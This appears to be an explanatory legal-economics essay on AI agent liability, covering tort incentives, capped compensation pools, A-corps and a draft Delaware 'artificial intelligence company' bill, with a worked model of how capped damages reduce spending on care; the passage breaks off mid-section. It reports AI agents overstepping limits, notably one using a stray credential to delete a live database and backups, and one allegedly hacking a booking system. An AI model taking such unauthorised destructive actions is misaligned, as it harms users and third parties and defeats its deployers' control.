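# Judgment-proof AI agents and developers' incentives to take care

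## How liability makes firms careful, and what changes when the defendant cannot pay

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages it is legally liable for. If a court orders a company to pay a million dollars but the company owns only fifty thousand, the victim gets at most fifty thousand. Economists have mostly studied how this limit affects the company's behavior before an accident. A company that can lose only fifty thousand dollars has a weak financial reason to prevent a million-dollar accident.

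Defendants who cannot pay for the harm they cause are an old problem, familiar from small trucking firms and oil-well operators, and AI agents give it a new form. An AI agent is a system that acts for a user with little or no human oversight. It can search files, write and run code, use login keys and contact outside services. Some legal proposals would make such an agent, or a company set up around it, liable for harm, but victims could collect only from a pool, meaning capital, insurance or a compensation fund set aside for the purpose. A liability shield would stop victims from collecting from the people who built the agent or put it to work.

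### Why the prospect of damages makes a firm careful

Tort law decides when the victim of an accident can recover losses from whoever caused it. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of tort law, treats it largely as a way to influence decisions people make before an accident happens. The main decision is how much care to take. Care means any spending or effort that reduces the chance or size of harm, such as testing, monitoring and safeguards.

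Suppose a firm runs an agent that has a 2 percent chance each year of destroying records worth $1 million. The expected harm (the chance multiplied by the loss) is $20,000 a year. The firm could halve the chance by spending $5,000 a year on a confirmation step and backups kept elsewhere. These safeguards would prevent $10,000 of expected harm a year, so they are worth having overall. If the firm must pay for lost records, it expects to save money by adding them, but if the victims bear the loss, it would spend $5,000 a year and save nothing.

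Courts hold firms liable under two main rules. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. It therefore bears the full expected cost of that harm and gains from any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. It has good reason to meet that standard, because falling even slightly short makes it liable for all the harm.

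In the simplest case, Shavell explains, strict liability and negligence produce the same level of care. Strict liability requires a court to measure the harm. Negligence also requires it to determine how much care was reasonable and how much the firm took, so the standard leaves out any precaution the court cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Much of what happens inside an AI company before a release may be equally hard for a court to see. The rules also differ in how they affect the scale of an activity. A firm that has met the negligence standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so those accidents give it no reason to run fewer agents.

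Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo said US courts were unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, though nobody has settled what reasonable care for an AI system is. The lawyer Hawthorne adds in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that reasonable care may not eliminate the risk that agents harm third parties, and in that case negligence may be the wrong framework for judging them.

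The European Union has gone further toward strict liability. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

Firms have other reasons to be careful, most obviously that customers avoid dangerous products. Shavell finds that this pressure can replace liability when buyers can see how risky each firm's product is. When buyers cannot tell firms apart, a firm that spends more on safety cannot charge more for it, and the incentive disappears. The incentive is also weak when the victim never bought anything. Axios reports a small case from Australia in which a user asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone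 else. The person who lost the place was not a customer in the transaction and could not have protected themselves by choosing a safer agent.

### Insurance, caps and companies with little to lose

Most firms buy liability insurance, under which an insurer pays the damages a firm owes in exchange for a premium. This creates moral hazard, the loss of care that follows when someone else bears the cost of harm. Governments worried about this for a long time. Shavell notes that the Soviet Union banned liability insurance, and that some American jurisdictions still do not allow it to cover punitive damages. But insurance can preserve the incentive to take care if the insurer can observe a firm's precautions and charge careful firms less. The threat of damages then affects the firm through its premium. An insurer that cannot observe precautions cannot adjust premiums in this way.

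A second weakness is that a statute, the limit of an insurance policy, or the defendant's assets may cap the amount victims can collect. Suppose the firm with the 2 percent risk is uninsured and owns $100,000. An accident still costs the victims $1 million, but it can cost the firm no more than $100,000. The $5,000 safeguard now lowers the firm's expected loss only from $2,000 to $1,000, so the firm does better without it, even though the danger and the liability rule are unchanged. Shavell considers the problem substantial because people and firms so often pose risks far larger than their wealth. For example, a person of modest means can start a devastating fire, and a small company's product can kill many people.

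A defendant can also be short of money by legal design. A limited company is a legal entity separate from its owners, and it can hold property, owe debts and be sued. Its creditors, including accident victims with a court judgment, can reach the company's assets but ordinarily not those of its owners. Someone who puts $100,000 into such a company can lose that money, but ordinarily not their house. This rule, called limited liability, has a legitimate purpose, since few people would buy shares if each purchase put everything they owned at risk. Courts set the separation aside in exceptional cases such as fraud. Otherwise, by deciding how much money to put in, the owners also decide how much a future victim will be able to collect.

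### Developer, deployer and agent

Three parties matter when an AI agent does damage: the developer, the deployer and the agent itself. The developer is the firm that builds the AI model or the agent, and the deployer is the person or firm that puts the agent to work. The deployer may also be the developer. A case from April 2026 shows how the three currently relate to one another, and that several firms can share the developer's role.

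PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. It was using Cursor, an Anysphere coding tool that has since become Grok Build, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder's account in Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the agent was working in a test copy of the software when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of storage holding the live database at Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the backups were stored close enough to the database to be deleted with it, all within nine seconds.

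Rental businesses lost reservations, and some could not find records for customers who had come to collect a car. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. Railway later restored the data. Fortune (2025) reported a similar earlier accident, in which an agent from the company Replit wiped a live database during a freeze on changes, deleting data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

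Suppose the PocketOS records had been permanently lost. The rental businesses would probably seek compensation first from PocketOS, the deployer, with which they had a contract. But PocketOS is small and could pay them only from its own funds and any insurance it has.

PocketOS could try to pass the loss on to Anysphere, but Anysphere's *Terms of Service* limit the company's total liability to a user to the greater of $100 or six months of that user's fees. A user who turns on automatic code execution also accepts the risk of data loss. Some business customers have a separate contract, Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* rule out damages for lost data and limit other damages to the previous twelve months' fees, even for claims of negligence or strict product liability. Those terms bind Anthropic's own customer, which in a chain like this one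 may well be the toolmaker rather than PocketOS.

The rental businesses signed nothing with Anysphere or Anthropic, so these limits should not bind them. They could sue either company in tort, but they would have to show that it was careless and that this helped cause the loss. The carelessness need not have been the only cause. Railway's missing confirmation step and PocketOS's stray key also played a part, and responsibility can be divided among several firms, as Axios notes. The new European directive would not help the rental businesses, because only natural persons can claim under it and it excludes data used for professional purposes. Where it does apply, it forbids contractual limits on liability to an injured person and can make the maker of a defective component liable, which might include the maker of a model.

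An AI agent owns nothing and cannot be sued. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, by the actuary Li, points out that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction; the law attributes what they do to their owners. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal considered the case of Jake Moffatt, who had booked a flight after a grandmother's death, relying on a chatbot on Air Canada's website that wrongly suggested a discount could be claimed afterwards. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission" (quoted on Barry Sookman's blog, 2024). It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate and awarded Moffatt $650.88, CTV News reported.

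The Air Canada ruling was a small-claims decision over a few hundred dollars, and it leaves harder cases open. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that American law is still unclear on how to divide blame between the firm that builds a model and the business that uses it. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned there that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is more confident in the existing rules, arguing that courts have dealt with uncertain causes before, for instance in medical malpractice, and that agents call for targeted changes to tort law rather than a new system. Both discussions concern when a developer or a deployer has to pay. A law that gave the agent its own legal standing and its own pool of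 assets, and shielded everyone else, would settle that question by making Air Canada's position correct.

### Paying victims and preventing harm

Damages compensate accident victims, and the prospect of paying damages gives firms a reason to prevent accidents. In an ordinary lawsuit, one payment does both, but an arrangement that compensates victims may not also keep firms careful.

A policy can deter carelessness or compensate victims without doing both. A fine that goes to the state deters firms but gives the victim nothing. A fund that collects the same fee from every firm can pay every victim in full, but a careless firm contributes no more than a careful one. Under the European directive, where the liable firm is insolvent, member states may use compensation schemes to pay the people it injured. This helps the victims but gives a thinly funded firm no reason to take more care. If compensation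 were the only aim, lawsuits would be a poor tool. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim, which is hard to justify unless the threat of a suit also prevents accidents.

The American government now expects liability to prevent harm. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". On this view, liability replaces new safety rules, so where liability has a gap, little else would make developers careful.

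If a $5 million compensation pool backs an agent whose accidents cost $50,000 each, victims are well protected, but the developer's incentive to take care depends on whether its own money is at risk. If the developer paid a fixed, nonrefundable sum into the pool, its accident costs are the same whether it tests the next version thoroughly or not at all. If it gets back whatever is left, or has to refill the pool after each accident, it can lose money, but only up to the size of the pool, so a $500 million accident would cost it no more than a $5 million one.

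Damages would come from the agent's pool, but people decide how much testing a model gets, which keys an agent can find and whether a deletion needs a second approval. In the PocketOS case, those people worked for Anthropic, Anysphere, Railway and PocketOS. If the pool becomes the only source of payment, which of them would still have a reason to spend on safety? Could an insurer backing the pool replace the incentive that liability used to provide?

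## Legal designs that make an AI agent answer from its own funds

When an AI agent compensates victims from its own pool of money, four details determine how much reason the people behind it still have to spend on safety: what funds the pool, how large it must be, whom the liability shield protects, and what pierces the shield, letting victims collect from those people. Similar-sounding proposals differ greatly on these points. In the most detailed, a draft Delaware bill, one clause shields the owner and another may require the owner to pay anyway.

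### The Roman peculium and its digital version

In Roman law, a slave owner could give an enslaved person a separate fund, the *peculium*, for doing business on the owner's behalf. The owner was liable for the business's debts only up to the value of the fund. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose a similar "digital peculium" for AI agents. The law could require an agent to have registered capital or insurance, in something like an escrow account, to cover the damage it might cause.

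The Roman slave owner and the modern deployer both profit from an agent they cannot fully control, and under this arrangement neither can lose more than the fund. This cap works tolerably for trade debts because creditors choose to deal with the agent. Someone selling goods on credit to a slave's business could ask about the fund first, and demand better terms or walk away if it seemed too small. The cap works much less well for accidents because victims cannot negotiate or refuse beforehand. The rental businesses in the PocketOS accident, for example, had never dealt with the agent that deleted their records.

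Leibo and colleagues don't say how large the fund should be. They also offer registered capital and insurance as alternatives, although an accident directly reduces the capital an owner has put up, while an insured owner pays only through later premiums.

A larger worry is an agent whose owner no one can find. An agent might earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner died, or its owner might hide behind anonymous companies. Maritime law deals with a similar problem by letting a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim. A court could likewise seize an agent's operating funds or stop its software.

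A fund clearly helps victims of an ownerless agent, who would otherwise have nobody to sue. But if the agent has a solvent owner, a fund with a cap attached takes away a defendant they could have sued. An owner who hides to escape liability also seems unlikely to register capital first, so the fund would mostly help when owners die or disappear after registering.

### The European Parliament's options and the expert group's answer

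The European Parliament (2017) considered a much wider liability shield in a resolution on robotics. It was a request to the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, and much of its liability section lists options to study. One option was to require producers or owners of certain categories of robot to buy insurance, as car owners already must. Another was a compensation fund. Manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contributed to the fund, or jointly bought insurance, could have limited liability in return. In the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused.

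This shield could cover the developer as well as the owner, but the European Parliament's resolution does not settle what the developer would pay for it. The developer might pay a one-off fee when the robot went on the market or make periodic payments over its lifetime. A one-off fee has the weakness of any fixed, nonrefundable payment into a pool. Periodic payments could at least rise after accidents, though the resolution does not call for that. It also does not decide whether all smart robots would share one fund or each category would have its own.

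Except for property damage, the resolution opposes capping the type or extent of damages merely because a robot caused the harm. An injured person should therefore recover in full, but it is unclear who would pay once the fund was empty if all its contributors also had limited liability. A public register would link each robot to its fund and list the contributors and the limit for property damage, so anyone about to deal with the robot could check them.

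The resolution is cautious about electronic persons. It places responsibility with a human "at least at the present stage", and it would give a robot's trainer more responsibility the longer the training lasted. Its annex, which sets out recommendations for the new law, keeps compulsory insurance and the fund but omits electronic persons and limited liability for contributors.

Two years later, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent panel set up by the Commission, rejected legal personality for autonomous systems. It argued in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) that the harm these systems cause "can and should be attributable to existing persons or bodies". An electronic person would supply a defendant where one is missing, but the experts thought the law could find enough existing defendants if legislators adjusted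 the rules.

Their main adjustment was strict liability for the operator, the person who controls the risk of running a system and benefits from it, at least where the system works in public spaces and can do significant harm. Sometimes both the business that decides to use the system and the firm that continually defines its features and provides technical support are operators. Liability should then fall on whichever has more control over the risk. In a case like PocketOS, where several firms influenced what the agent could do, such a rule might make a larger company liable instead of the small deployer. Producers would also be strictly liable for defects, including those introduced by later updates, and could not defend themselves by arguing that nobody could have known of the problem at the time.

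The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies still supported a role for insurance and compensation funds. It found compulsory insurance more suitable the more frequent or severe the harm, and the less likely the operator was to be able to pay. Compensation funds could help people who had a valid claim but could not collect on it. In this design, the pooled money adds to what victims can get from the liable firm, whereas in the peculium it limits what they can get.

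The experts' reasoning depends on a court being able to attribute the harm to a person or company. That is possible when a known company sells an agent to a known customer, as in every accident in the previous section, but not with the orphaned agents that worry Leibo and colleagues. They consider requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor and conclude that this would not be enough. Owners can die or hide, and even an owner who is present may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. Strict liability, however, removes that argument without creating a new legal person.

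### Algorithmic corporations

American scholars have since revived the idea of separate legal status for a different reason. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the difficulty of working out which AI caused a harm. In its example, a phone user lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and one of the agents involved connects the house to a defense contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved the connection.

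One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI could act for it only with a secure digital key or a narrower permission derived from that key, such as permission to spend up to $100. Each action would leave a signed record traceable to the A-corp and, through a register, to its human owner. The law would treat anything done with the key or a derived permission as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp could not escape a claim by blaming a rogue subagent.

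An A-corp pays claims from whatever it owns, which comes from its owner's investment and its own earnings. Arbel and colleagues describe no fixed minimum of capital or insurance. They expect A-corps to have varying amounts of capital, and trading partners to refuse important deals with those that seem unable to cover the damage they might do. They acknowledge that this pressure doesn't protect people who never chose to deal with an A-corp, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle. They conclude that registration will eventually have to be compulsory for agents that act in public.

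A register would help the pedestrian find the right A-corp, but if the injury costs $500,000 and the A-corp owns $5,000, the pedestrian can recover at most $5,000 from it. Accidents between strangers are therefore as good a reason to require a minimum amount of capital as they are to require registration.

By default, the human owners of an A-corp would have limited liability and could lose only their stake. Arbel and colleagues argue that making owners pay does not deter harm that no human could practicably have prevented, and that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps. But they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed that owners should pay more.

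They also keep every existing exception to limited liability, and want courts to apply these exceptions aggressively because new entities are so easy to create. Courts could make owners pay if an A-corp had too little capital, if the owners mixed its assets with their own, or if it served as a cover for fraud. Owners would also be liable for wrongdoing they directly ordered. Anyone who negligently created a harmful AI system, usually the developer, could not use the A-corp as a defense. In principle, then, the developer would be as exposed to negligence claims as it is today.

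Unlike the European proposals, the A-corp is also meant to make the AI itself careful. AIs need money and computing power to pursue their goals. If damages come out of the A-corp's property, the AIs that manage it have a reason to avoid causing harm, so they will check the subagents they use and grant permissions sparingly. A-corps that do this badly will run out of money and disappear. The argument requires only that AIs behave as if they were pursuing goals and could recognize that losing resources would set those goals back. They don't have to be conscious or fear anything.

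Even if this works as intended, the AI manager, like the underfunded firm in the previous section, has too little reason to prevent an accident that costs more than the A-corp owns. The manager can restrict what a subagent may spend, but it cannot take the precautions that only a developer can, such as training the model carefully and testing it for long enough before release.

The funds available to pay claims can also shrink. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner who disliked how an A-corp's AIs were using its assets might withdraw everything as dividends and wind the company down. Existing law lets creditors reverse some transfers that debtors make to evade them, but it is harder to recover money that an owner withdrew in good faith before any accident.

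### How Delaware would fund an artificial intelligence company

Delaware has gone furthest toward writing such a company into law. In June 2026 a state committee proposed a bill to create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) combines the new form with a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt participants from particular rules. More than two million companies have their legal home in Delaware, so a form that succeeds there could spread quickly.

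An AIC has a single owner, called the member, who appoints an AI agent to manage it. Only Delaware entities can apply to the sandbox, so during the trial the member will always be a company, partnership or trust. An AIC cannot be the member of another AIC. Each test may last up to 24 months, and the AIC may test its product only on "counterparties", which include businesses and other organizations but not individuals. Consumers therefore cannot take part in the transactions, but they could still be harmed in accidents, so the application form asks about risks to the public.

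The member pays for the pool. It must put in enough cash, or securities that are nearly as good as cash, to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". Section 81-102 defines this by five tests, and the AIC has to pass all of them on any date when the question arises:

- It is able to continue as a going concern, which means roughly that it is not about to fail.
- It has sufficient capital for the businesses in which it engages.
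- It can pay its debts as they fall due in the ordinary course.
- Its total assets exceed its total liabilities, including contingent liabilities, plus a minimum capital amount.
- Its cash and near-cash at least equal that minimum capital amount.

The draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum capital amount. It contains no figure or formula, and it does not require the Secretary to relate the amount to the harm an agent could do. A minimum of either $10,000 or $10 million would satisfy the text.

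Contingent liabilities are debts that may or may not fall due, such as the damages at stake in a pending lawsuit. Suppose the minimum is $250,000, and an AIC has $400,000 in cash and owes its suppliers $100,000. It passes the asset test because its cash exceeds the minimum plus its debts, which total $350,000. Then someone sues it for $200,000. If the claim counts in full, the AIC needs more than $550,000 and fails. If the claim is weighted by a 20 percent chance of success, it counts as $40,000, so the AIC needs more than $390,000 and passes. The draft has no rule for choosing between these methods.

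The "sufficient capital" test is the only one that depends on how dangerous the business is. It is also the vaguest, and a court might have to apply it after an accident, when the cost is known. A reporter from the news site Spotlight Delaware asked the bill's principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough", but added that no company would do so in the real world. A nuclear plant would need an enormous sum, but it is much harder to say how much capital would be sufficient for an agent with access to a hundred customers' databases.

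The draft protects the pool better than the A-corp proposal does. While it is operating, an AIC may not pay money out to its member if that would leave it without adequate capital, and a member who knowingly takes such a payment must repay the excess. But outsiders would struggle to find out how much the pool holds. The records that participants submit to the regulators are exempt from Delaware's freedom-of-information law. An AIC must tell its counterparties that a liability shield exists, but the required disclosures do not include its capital, although the sandbox committee could add it. The register in the 2017 European resolution would have published the limit from the start.

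### What the Delaware shield covers and what pierces it

Section 81-303 gives the member ordinary limited liability. If the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the act, a victim cannot hold the member liable just by arguing that the AIC was only the member's instrument, or that it acted as the member's agent, much as an employee acts for an employer. If the AIC was not adequately capitalized, the victim can use either argument, but would still have to win one of them.

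Even if the AIC is well funded, its member is liable in two cases. The member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or for a "willful violation of law". It is also liable if it caused or allowed the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, fell outside the company's stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" to include violations by someone who should have known that the law prohibited the conduct, so ignorance of the law may be a poor defense.

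Section 81-302 probably matters more for safety than either exception. It preserves any liability that other law imposes on a person for their own conduct. If a member carelessly gave its agent access to a live database, a victim could still sue the member. The shield removes liability for the agent's mistakes where the victim cannot prove a mistake by the member. Members therefore still face negligence claims, but these give them little reason to take precautions that a court cannot observe. A member would still worry about a missing confirmation step, but less about whether it had tested the agent on enough unusual cases.

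The draft also makes it easier to win a case against the AIC itself, because a court would presume that an AI agent intended any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. This would partly close the gap that Gabriel Weil warned about, since the AIC would be responsible for what its agent did, up to the limit of its funds.

The shield protects only the AIC's member, so it mainly benefits the deployer. A developer that sells its model to the member gets no protection from Section 81-303 and still faces ordinary claims for negligence or defective products. If the developer forms its own AIC to run its agent, it becomes the member and has the shield, but the rule about a person's own conduct should still cover how it built and tested the agent.

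### Does the duty to add capital undo the cap?

Under Section 81-402, the member "must make additional capital contributions as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Section 81-403 makes the member liable to the AIC for those contributions, even if the member has dissolved or cannot perform. It also allows the AIC's creditors, including an accident victim who wins a judgment against the AIC, to enforce the duty on the AIC's behalf.

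If an AIC with $1 million in cash, no other debts and a minimum capital amount of $250,000 loses a lawsuit and owes $10 million, it needs assets of more than $10.25 million to be adequately capitalized again. The member must therefore put in more than $9.25 million. If the victim can enforce that duty, the member pays the rest of the judgment and also restores the minimum capital, so the member's liability is no longer capped. Contingent liabilities also count, so the duty might begin as soon as the victim files the claim.

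The wording of the capital clauses supports this result. They make no exception for debts from accidents, and they expressly give creditors the power to enforce. The shield applies to liability that falls on the member "solely by reason of being or acting as a member". A victim could argue that the duty to add capital is a separate obligation that the member owes to the AIC and has failed to meet.

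The member would reply that the shield rules out paying the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", and that an unlimited duty to top up the company is an indirect contribution. It could add that the test in Section 81-303 is whether the AIC had adequate capital at the time of the harmful act, which would hardly matter if the member had to cover any later shortfall.

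A court that wanted to preserve the shield could treat the duty as a condition for staying in business, so that after a large loss the member could either add capital or close the AIC. The draft gives this reading some support because it lets a court dissolve an AIC for inadequate capital. After dissolution, the rules for remaining claims allow victims to pursue the member only for assets it received from the AIC when the company closed. On this view, creditors could use Section 81-403 only to recover money that the member should have put in before the accident. However, a contribution that fell due before dissolution appears to be an asset of the AIC. Whoever winds up the company has to collect it, and no clause cancels it.

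The bill's supporters intend it to shield owners from liability. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that this protection is the incentive to join the sandbox, and compared the AIC to any limited liability company. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Delaware Contemplates an "Artificial Intelligence Company"* that Ann Lipton questioned on the Business Law Prof Blog whether the entity would give owners that protection. Jenkins has the opposite worry, and asks why anyone would want a legal entity that protects the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

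Both worries are reasonable, because the capital clauses taken literally give the owner very little protection, while a reading that follows the bill's purpose lets victims collect only from the pool. The literal reading seems to fit the text better, but a judge may hesitate to conclude that the legislature created a new kind of limited company and abolished its limited liability a few sections later. One added sentence could settle the matter. Until then, the owner has to allow for the chance of paying in full, which is some reason to take care.

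Even the literal reading would not fully compensate every victim, because the member can pay no more than it owns. The member can be a Delaware limited liability company whose owners are also shielded. Suppose a large firm sets up such a company with $1.5 million, and the company puts $500,000 of that into an AIC. Victims can then recover at most $1.5 million, unless a court also holds the large firm liable. The Delaware General Assembly draft requires an applicant to prove that it is adequately capitalized itself. But the draft uses the definition written for the AIC, which doesn't specify a minimum, and the continuing duty to maintain capital covers only the AIC's capital.

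Some of the pool may also go to others. An AIC must reimburse its member for costs the member incurs in lawsuits because it is the member, unless the claim arises from a breach of certain duties to the AIC. If the AIC becomes insolvent, its $1,000 annual tax has first priority.

### Insurance, the supporters' case and the bill's prospects

Section 81-704 of the draft allows an AIC to buy liability insurance, but nothing in the draft requires it, and a policy would not count toward the cash test. An AIC could therefore operate with no insurer inspecting its agent or pricing its risk. The member's own cash is at stake, which gives it a direct reason to take care up to that amount. Beyond that, outside pressure would come from officials, who can suspend a test or order the AIC dissolved, and from lawsuits over the member's own conduct.

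Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue for the bill on the grounds that autonomous agents can already do business and a ban would not stop them. They say that giving an agent a legal identity creates a definite target for damages and makes its conduct traceable. They also argue that if the United States does not provide a lawful way for agents to do business, the activity will move offshore or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. They stress that the shield exists only inside the sandbox, that criminal and consumer-protection law still apply, and that the program ends after 30 months, by which time legislators would have a record to learn from.

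The argument about experiment is good, because a small trial with businesses as counterparties is a sensible way to find out how often such companies cause harm and whether their capital covers it. The argument about a definite target is weaker, because an AIC must have a named Delaware member, the kind of owner victims can already find and sue, as Moffatt did with Air Canada. The bill does nothing about agents that have no owner, since an AIC without a member has to dissolve. Its supporters could fairly answer that current law is unsettled when an owner could not have foreseen what an agent did, and that an AIC would at least be liable then.

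Both writers have a stake in the bill. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, who would set the minimum capital amount and chair the sandbox committee. Nay founded and runs Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. According to Spotlight Delaware, Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of entity would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". These interests don't make their argument wrong, but a state that collects a fee from every AIC has some reason to keep the minimum capital amount low enough to attract them, and the people harmed may live outside Delaware.

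*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on November 19, 2026, that nobody had yet introduced the draft bill in the General Assembly. State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, had already told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it until 2027. The bill will need a three-fifths majority in each house because it imposes a tax. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it, but Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC into Delaware's permanent law if the trial goes well.

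| Design | What funds the pool | How large it must be | Whom the shield protects | What pierces the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital peculium (2025) | Registered capital or insurance | No figure | The owner | No rule proposed |
| European robotics resolution (2017) | Compulsory insurance and a compensation fund | No figure; a cap for property damage only | Contributors: manufacturer, programmer, owner or user | No rule proposed |
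| European expert group (2019) | Insurance for riskier uses, with funds as a backstop | No figure | Nobody | No shield to pierce |
| A-corp (2026) | The owner's investment and the A-corp's earnings | No fixed minimum | The human owners | Too little capital, mixed assets, fraud, or the owner's own wrongdoing |
| Delaware AIC (2026 draft) | The member's cash | Five tests and a minimum that the Secretary of State sets | The member | Fraud, willful violations, business outside the stated purpose, or the member's own conduct; possibly the duty to add capital |

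## How a limit on what victims can collect reduces spending on safety

A digital peculium, an A-corp and a Delaware AIC all limit what an accident victim can collect, either by law or because the money runs out. Economists worked out in the 1980s how such a limit affects spending on safety. Summers (1983) published part of the argument first, in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, and most later work builds on the version in Shavell (1986), *The Judgment Proof Problem*. How much the limit reduces spending on safety depends on details that the proposals for AI agents mostly leave open.

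### The developer's choice under strict liability

Suppose a developer is strictly liable for accidents but victims can collect only from a pool. The developer funds the pool and keeps whatever victims do not claim. It has one decision to make, which is how much to spend on care each year. Call that amount x. More spending lowers the chance of an accident, p(x), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. An accident does harm H, and A is the most that victims can collect. The developer's expected cost is

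x + p(x) · min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. The expected cost to everyone, victims included, is x + p(x) · H.

The developer keeps adding care as long as another dollar cuts its expected damages by more than a dollar. It stops where

−p′(x) · min(H, A) = 1

Here −p′(x) is the drop in the chance of an accident from spending one more dollar on care. If A, the most that victims can collect, is at least as large as the harm H, the developer spends as much on care as society would want. If A is smaller than H, each dollar of care saves the developer less than it saves society as a whole, so the developer spends too little. The smaller A is, the less the developer spends, and below some level of A it spends nothing.

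Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose an accident costs $10 million and its annual probability is p(x) = 0.10 · exp(−x/$100,000), where x is spending on care. With no care, the probability is 10 percent, and roughly every $69,000 of spending halves the remaining risk. Under the stopping rule, the developer adds care until its expected damages fall to $100,000 a year.

If victims can collect the full $10 million, the developer spends about $230,000 on care, which lowers the risk to 1 percent and expected damages to $100,000. If the pool holds $2 million, expected damages fall to $100,000 at a risk of 5 percent, so the developer spends about $69,000 to halve the risk once, then stops. Halving the risk again would cost another $69,000 but reduce expected damages by only $50,000. If the pool holds $1 million, expected damages are $100,000 before the developer spends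 anything, so it takes no care.

| Most that victims can collect | Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Developer's expected cost | Expected harm left with victims | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $230,000 | 1% | $330,000 | $0 | $330,000 |
| $5 million | $161,000 | 2% | $261,000 | $100,000 | $361,000 |
| $2 million | $69,000 | 5% | $169,000 | $400,000 | $569,000 |
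| $1 million | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |

Compared with full liability, the $2 million pool saves the developer $161,000 a year and costs victims $400,000.

As the ceiling falls, the total cost rises slowly at first and then faster. Lowering the ceiling from $10 million to $5 million adds only $31,000, while lowering it from $2 million to $1 million adds $431,000. Below $1 million, the developer spends nothing on care, so ceilings of $250,000 and $900,000 leave the same 10 percent risk, although the higher one pays victims more. Delaware's minimum capital amount could therefore look substantial and improve compensation without making anyone more careful.

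The sharp cutoff at $1 million comes from the formula. A developer with a small pool will still take the first precautions if they cost very little, as adding a confirmation step before a deletion may. The model also leaves out customers, regulators and lawsuits over the developer's own conduct, all of which could keep care above the figures in the table.

The algebra is the same whatever the reason A is low. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, therefore treat insolvency, corporate limited liability and statutory caps as one problem. Limited liability or a cap gives a rich developer the same incentives as a poor one. A start-up can have the problem without either protection. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic case, because early-stage companies with little money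 often provide them.

A low ceiling reduces care even further when agents are hard to trace. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish defendants who cannot pay from defendants who "disappear" because nobody can find them or prove what they did. In the simple model used here, the two problems reduce care equally: a $2 million ceiling on a $10 million accident has the same effect as a one-in-five chance of having to pay for all of it. If the developer has a $2 million pool and victims can trace only half of its agent's accidents, it expects to pay $1 million per accident, and its spending on care falls from $69,000 to nothing. A register like the one Arbel and colleagues propose could therefore improve safety even if it left the pool unchanged.

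### Why negligence holds up better

Now suppose the developer is liable only for negligence, and courts set the standard of care at the efficient level, $230,000 in the example. The developer compares the cost of meeting the standard with the cost of ignoring it.

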